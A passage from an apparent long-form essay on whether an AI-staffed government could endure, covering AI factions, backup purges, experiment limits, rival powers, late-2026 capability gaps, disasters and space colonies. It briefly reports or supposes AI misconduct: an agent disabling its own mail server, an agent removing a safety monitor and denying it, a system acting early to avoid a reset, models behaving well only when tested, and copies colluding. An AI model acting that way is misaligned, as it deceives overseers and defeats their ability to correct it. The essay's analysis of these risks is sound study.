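They may also answer to different principals, the people or bodies on whose behalf they act. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a small case in which an AI agent had been trusted with a secret by someone other than its owner, and had to choose between obeying its owner and keeping the secret. It disabled its own mail server, apparently without realising that its owner would then be unable to use it. The paper leaves open who should decide between such values when an agent's supplier and its owner want different things. In a government, the army's copy might be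 loyal to a general and the courts' copy to a chief justice.

Finally, AI systems may receive updates at different times. An army might refuse to install a new version until its engineers had checked it for sabotage, while the courts installed it at once. For months or years, their systems would follow different versions of the rules, and each could correctly report that it was obeying its instructions.

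Disagreement among AI systems produces a faction only when several of them can recognise their allies, act together and control something valuable. Identical copies have an advantage because each can predict what the others would do without sending a message that an inspector might read. A shared flaw that gave one copy a reason to rebel would give every copy the same reason at the same time.

An institution that used several designs instead would face the same trade-off as the designers of the nightwatchmen on space probes. Suppose five AI systems guard the state, any three of them could seize it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of turning disloyal in a given year. If they are identical and always turn together, the chance of a takeover is 1 per cent. If they are five unrelated designs that fail independently, the chance that three or more turn in the same year is about 1 in 100,000, but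 the chance that at least one does is nearly 5 per cent. Using unrelated designs would therefore make takeovers much rarer but incidents of disloyalty more common. That seems worthwhile if the institution can deal with one disloyal system at a time, but not if each incident starts a fight.

### Whether factions would end an order

Factions are most likely to break up an order when each controls its own forces. Branches of the same communist party governed Yugoslavia's six republics, but from 1969 each republic also had its own territorial defence force. In June 1991 Slovenia declared independence and used its force against the federal army, which withdrew after a ten-day conflict. An order that gave the army's copy of an AI system its own weapons factories, and the treasury's copy its own data centres, would create similar opportunities to break away.

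Factions may bargain when fighting would do them too much harm, and the bargain can last a long time even if it isn't what any of them wanted. Lebanon's leaders agreed in 1943 that the president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. The arrangement survived the civil war of 1975 to 1990, although the settlement that ended the war replaced the six-to-five ratio of Christian to Muslim seats in parliament with equal numbers.

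AI systems might bargain more easily than people do. Two copies that could inspect each other's workings would know whether a promise was sincere, and they could design a joint successor that gave weight to both their aims. The order would continue without a visible break, but each merger would move it a little further from its founders' intentions.

A central authority could also suppress factions, and with AI it would lose much less by doing so. Stalin's purge of 1937 and 1938 killed three of the Red Army's five marshals and a large share of its senior commanders, and the army performed badly against Finland in the winter of 1939. An institution that purged its AI officers could replace them with earlier copies the same day and lose only what the officers had learned since the last backup. It might therefore purge at the first sign of disagreement, before a faction had organised.

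Even if an institution could easily purge factions by restoring its AI systems from backups, the restored copies would return to the same tasks and might develop the same disagreements. The institution would have to reset them before new factions had time to form, and would lose useful knowledge each time. A system that expected a reset to erase an aim it cared about would also have a reason to act first. The most serious problem is that someone has to decide which side has drifted. If the army's copy and the treasury's copy each accuse the other of betraying the constitution, whoever controls the backups will choose the winner, and may do so for reasons of their own.

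If one body controls updates, backups and permissions, factions seem more likely to change what an AI-run order does than to destroy it. Without such a body, the systems would be closer to separate states with a common origin. The remaining danger is that the controlling body itself splits, since no higher authority could reset it.

### What short experiments can show

Each round in the investment experiments represented three months, so the longest runs simulated about 18 years. But the models processed only perhaps a hundred thousand tokens in that time, and nothing changed except their input text. They did not retrain, redesign themselves or gain any power, all of which an institution meant to last for centuries would do.

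The number of runs is also small for such a purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no misaligned new investments in 240 runs with a change of goal. If the runs were independent, the standard 3/n rule puts the true failure rate below about 1.25 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An institution that carried out a million similar tasks a year could still see more than ten thousand failures. Whether they mattered would depend on how many the institution caught, which the experiment did not test.

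Experiments are better at revealing how AI systems fail. They can show, without a century of data, that a model can inherit its predecessor's mistakes or that a group can acquire a bias its members lacked. They can also show which weaknesses developers are able to fix. Drift under simple pressure was severe in models from 2024 and almost absent in the 2025 models that Menon and colleagues tested, which suggests that it was a defect of early systems and not a permanent feature of AI. Much stronger models have since replaced those, but greater capability has not ended disobedience. In October 2026 OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

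Mowshowitz writes that under the new Model Spec, models should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. If models follow that rule, their behaviour in tests will be better evidence of how they behave in real use. But a disloyal model could follow it only during tests, much as some Volkswagen cars met emissions limits only when they were being tested.

Researchers could extend the handover experiment by passing one institution's files through hundreds of successive models, giving some copies updates before others, and measuring how much drift each successor corrected and how much it added. They could also introduce facts that the original instructions did not cover and see whether separate copies interpreted them the same way. But these tests could only use models that people already knew how to build, while a real institution would eventually have to hand over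 to designs that did not exist when its founders ran the tests.

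## Whether rivals and shocks would still break up a settled order

An order whose AI systems stayed loyal for centuries could still lose to a better-armed neighbour or collapse after a disaster nobody intended. The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan came closer than most rulers to removing threats at home, but the arrival of foreign warships still set off their fall.

### Why control of one country has not been enough

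Japan's shoguns had to control about 260 regional lords. From 1635 they made the lords spend every other year in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The journeys and second households used up money that might have paid for armies. After troops crushed a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries. The regime also survived a fire in 1657 that destroyed most of Edo, and a famine in the 1780s that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

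The threat from the American squadron that reached Japan in 1853 led the shoguns to loosen their own controls. In 1862 they cut the time that lords had to spend in Edo, so that the lords could pay for coastal defences, and let the hostages go home. Two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought Western weapons. Chōshū defeated the shogun's forces in 1866, and less than two years later the two domains overthrew the regime. The shoguns' method of preventing rebellion had worked only while no foreign power threatened the country. Anyone estimating how long such an order would last would have missed this if they had treated internal and external dangers as independent.

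In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel notes that Europe never again had an empire like Rome's, whereas in China and many other regions one large empire tended to follow another. He told Stanford News (2019) that Rome's fall freed Europeans to experiment and compete, and that this made the modern world possible.

European states that could not adapt to competition fared badly. In Poland-Lithuania, any member of parliament could block a law, which made it difficult to raise taxes for an army. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country between 1772 and 1795. The Mongols conquered China in 1279 and the Manchus did so from 1644, but both kept the office of emperor and much of the bureaucracy. They probably had less reason to replace these institutions because China had no neighbor of similar size.

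Europe's division was itself very durable. A review of Scheidel's book in Reason suggests why nobody ended it after 1450. Several powers adopted gunpowder warfare at about the same time, so none gained a decisive lead, and alliances formed against whichever came closest to dominance. The review also raises the question of why Europe took so long to pull ahead economically if competition drives innovation. That delay matters for permanence because rivals may leave an isolated order alone for centuries before one of them invents something that can break it.

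### How outside competition could end

Outside competition could end if one power gained a decisive lead, if the leading powers agreed on a joint order, or if defence became so strong that each power could keep what it had.

A decisive lead or a joint order could produce a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Under his definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

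Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects that being the highest authority does not guarantee the first of these powers. Some threats, perhaps including the exhaustion of usable energy, might destroy an agency whatever it did, even if it could delay them. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but a threat a trillion years away would matter little to most rulers.

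A more practical objection is that a singleton only has to preserve its own supremacy. A democratic world government could change its laws and aims at every election and still be a singleton.

Agreements among powers have usually lasted only while each party expected to do worse by leaving. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. AI systems that enforced a treaty, as MacAskill imagines, would need enough force to defeat any signatory, including one that had become much stronger since signing. The powers would therefore have to create something close to a singleton and trust whoever built it.

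Two governments handing their armies to shared AI systems would also have to decide who disarmed first. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned before the controls began, and the talks failed. Governments sharing AI systems would face the same problem unless they could hand over their armies in many small steps and check each one.

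Strong defences can last for centuries and still fail eventually. The land walls of Constantinople, built in the early fifth century, kept out attackers for about a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon breached them in 1453. Nuclear weapons have since made it extremely dangerous to invade a country that has them. But a country that is safe from invasion can still change from within, as the Soviet Union did when it collapsed. Defence alone could therefore make the division of the world permanent while the governments in it still changed.

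### Whether one country could outgrow the others

A country would normally need military superiority to dominate the world. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. It describes its conclusions as speculative.

The argument assumes that AGI turns output into labour. A country could spend its income on AI systems and robots, which would produce more income to spend on more of them. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. In the essay's simple model, a country's output after t years is

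Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the same for every country. If the leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and everyone else forms one economy with 40 per cent, the leader's share rises to 86 per cent by the time it has grown tenfold, and to 98 per cent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would stay at 60 per cent.

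The formula gives infinite output at a finite date, so it can describe only a limited period. The essay assumes that growth could become very fast before physical limits stopped it, and that the number of factories and machines could eventually double within weeks.

If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would grow as a single economy, so the leading country would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and by the essay's estimate, a similar rise in the AI transition would take the American share to about 70 per cent. America and its allies together already produce more than half.

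The leader would also have to do without foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone, and in the essay's scenario, a sudden stop in trade temporarily cuts output to a third of its previous level. The essay argues that a government might accept this if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster, or might use the threat to negotiate better terms.

Copying is a stronger objection. Rivals can hack or spy on the leader's laboratories, take apart its robots, or train their own models on the outputs of its models. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. For example, American AI might direct workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots in Germany, and those robots would then build the next generation there. The essay concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated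 effort to stop technology from spreading. According to the essay, a bloc of allies that excludes authoritarian rivals is the most likely to make that effort, though a small group that had seized power might also try.

The Trump administration's stated plan works partly against this. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which left non-industrial countries far behind, and describes American dominance through technology exports. Exports might make other countries dependent on American suppliers, but they would also give them machines to study.

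An economic lead could disappear even if nobody copied the leader at first. Once the leader approached the limits of technology, its growth would slow and others could catch up. The essay suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming most of the solar system's energy and materials while it was ahead, which could turn a lead of a few years into a permanent difference in resources.

The essay sets military action aside, which is its most important omission. A nuclear-armed government that expected to become irrelevant within five years would have strong reasons to threaten war in the first year. Whoever led in AI would have to deter that threat, buy the rival off or disarm it, and only disarming it would clearly end the competition. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take control of the world. Soviet spies in the American bomb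 project helped end the monopoly.

### How large the leads were in late 2026

The gaps between the leading American laboratories were small and changed quickly. On 27 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's best model at 58 on its general index, OpenAI's at 57 and Google's at 50. On 18 November the firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put a new Google model at 61. Anthropic's newest model scores 65 on the firm's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, so Google's gap to the leader fell from eight points to four in about three weeks.

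The ranking of the laboratories also depends on the test. Six models shared first place across the nine tests in the October index, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design and finance.

China was further behind, though estimates differ. Stanford's AI Index report put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret, because a small difference in score can take months to close. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the gap in time, and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed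 by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

The difference can be much greater for abilities that matter in a conflict. In July 2026 NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described British and American government tests of how well an earlier Moonshot model could attack computer systems. The Moonshot model scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

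Forecasts differ on whether China can keep pace with America in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). About 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of strong developers to America's three leaders, so the failure of one Chinese company would not end the competition. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that export controls and a crackdown on training with American models' outputs could leave China up to nine months behind. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, however, reports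 trade data suggesting that smugglers evaded the export controls by moving $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

Open-weight models are the clearest evidence of how fast AI spreads. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same scores as leading open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

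Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably a better guide. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private or held-out questions in October, the open-weight gap widened from three points to 12, although it also replaced several of the tests.

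Even a lag of ten months would be short compared with the time most countries need to build an army or a chip industry. But a lag in months can mean a larger lead in ability if progress accelerates. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. If L is the lag and D the doubling time, closed models can handle tasks

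2^(L/D)

times as long. With Mozilla's figures this is about 1.7 times. If AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks 21 times as long.

A lead also has to last long enough for its owner to build something with it. Forethought's essay considers a company that has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and factories, with nine months left before it loses its lead. To overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion in that time, it would have to double its capital every month. At that rate, if it had only 93 days, its capital would double about three times, to about $8 trillion.

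In late 2026, no laboratory or country seemed to have a decisive lead in released models. The gaps between unreleased models could be larger, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores privately before they released anything. A lead would matter most if AI sped up AI research, and unreleased models would be the first to do that, so the public scores are weakest as evidence about that scenario.

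### Pandemics, disasters and other shocks

An order without rivals would still suffer disasters, but it might survive them more easily. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people, by common estimates, and the English and French monarchies survived it. Smallpox did more political damage in Mexico in 1520, when it killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac and many of his soldiers a few months before a Spanish army and its local allies besieged the capital. The Tokugawa shogunate survived fires and famines while it had no such enemy.

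AI systems do not catch human diseases, so a pandemic would not stop an automated government from working, but it could kill the few people who gave the orders or kept the machines running. A regime could reduce that danger by keeping these people apart and training replacements. If its aim was to serve a human population, though, backups of its software would not bring back the people who died.

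Most natural disasters are local, so copies of its software on several continents would protect an order from earthquakes and floods. Solar storms and the largest volcanic eruptions can affect much larger areas. In March 1989 a solar storm shut down Quebec's power grid within about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for hours. A stronger storm could damage grids on several continents, and an AI-staffed order would depend on electricity more than any government has. The largest eruptions could cool the whole planet for years. They happen about once every 17,000 years, according to a 2018 estimate by Jonathan Rougier and colleagues, so an order that lasted a million years would have to survive about 60 of them. Spare equipment and stored energy would help more against either threat than extra copies of the software.

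War has ended many orders that seemed secure. The German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires all collapsed during or soon after the First World War. Scattering data centres, weapons and commanders makes an order harder to destroy in one attack, but it also makes it easier for one part to break away. A government with rivals would therefore have to weigh the risk of invasion against the risk of civil war. A singleton, meaning a single power that governs the whole world, would face only the risk of civil war, so it could keep its forces closer together.

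A supply failure could bring down an order even if its software was perfectly safe. If a tenth of its remaining chips wore out each year and it could not replace them, it would have about a third of them left after ten years. Chip production involves many steps that only one or two firms can perform. If 50 essential steps each had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one failed would be about 5 per cent. A second, independent supplier for every step would reduce that to about 1 in 20,000. A world government could pay for this duplication, but a single country would find it much harder. Stewart reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply chain.

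Uniformity is most dangerous when the fault lies in the systems themselves. Irish farmers of the 1840s relied heavily on one variety of potato, and a disease that destroyed it led to a famine in which about a million people died. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Being spread around the world did not protect them, because they had all received the same file. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

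An order that had replaced its technicians with copies of the same AI system might have nobody left to make such repairs. Backups would help only if they were older than the fault and the order could start them without the failed systems. Using several different AI designs would contain the damage but make it harder to tell whether one of them had drifted. The order could also keep a small, separate repair force with its own software, and perhaps some human engineers.

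### Whether space would restore competition

Settling space could protect an order from any disaster confined to one planet, but it could also create new rivals. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that such rivals are a serious danger. Societies on different worlds would grow apart and have less reason to spare one another, and the technology for steering asteroids away from a planet could also steer them towards it. Deudney also worries about concentrated power, because whoever controlled the space around Earth might dominate everyone on the surface, and rulers of sealed colonies would control their subjects' air. He thinks humanity should give up large-scale colonisation for the foreseeable future.

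Supporters of settlement think staying on Earth is the greater risk. In 2019 the astronomer Milan Ćirković answered a similar argument by the philosopher Torres, and maintained that colonisation remains humanity's only long-term option. Asteroids also seem a poor weapon, because they would usually take years to arrive, and the intended victims could see them coming and might deflect them. A missile would be quicker and easier to aim.

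Deudney's two fears are unlikely to come true in the same colony at the same time, but each could come true at a different distance from Earth. A message from Earth takes between three and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and a ship takes months. A government on Earth could govern Mars about as closely as Spain governed Peru, and could keep much better records. Mars might still break away, as Peru did in the 1820s. If the colony were at the nearest star, the government would wait more than eight years for an answer to any order. It would have to send enforcers with the settlers, like the nightwatchmen that Forethought has proposed for space probes, or accept that the colony would govern itself.

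Independent colonies would be rivals only if they could harm one another. If attacking across interstellar distances is as hard as some writers expect, a rebellious colony could ignore the old order without threatening it. If a thousand colonies each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of rebelling, there would be a rebellion about every ten years, but the order might still survive in the other colonies each time.

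Settlement could even give an order a chance of lasting indefinitely although every colony had a constant risk of failing. Suppose that each colony founds new ones at a rate b and fails at a lower rate d, and that failures are independent. Starting from n colonies, the chance that all of them and their descendants eventually disappear is

(d/b)ⁿ

If colonies establish new ones twice as often as they fail, an order with one colony has an even chance of dying out, while an order with ten has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. This would not hold if colonies had nowhere new to settle, or if they all ran software with the same hidden flaw.

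The colonies would also have to copy their institutions faithfully. Otherwise, the kind of selection Hendrycks expects among AI systems would favour the rules that let a colony found new colonies fastest, unless an enforcer could stop that colony's ships from leaving.
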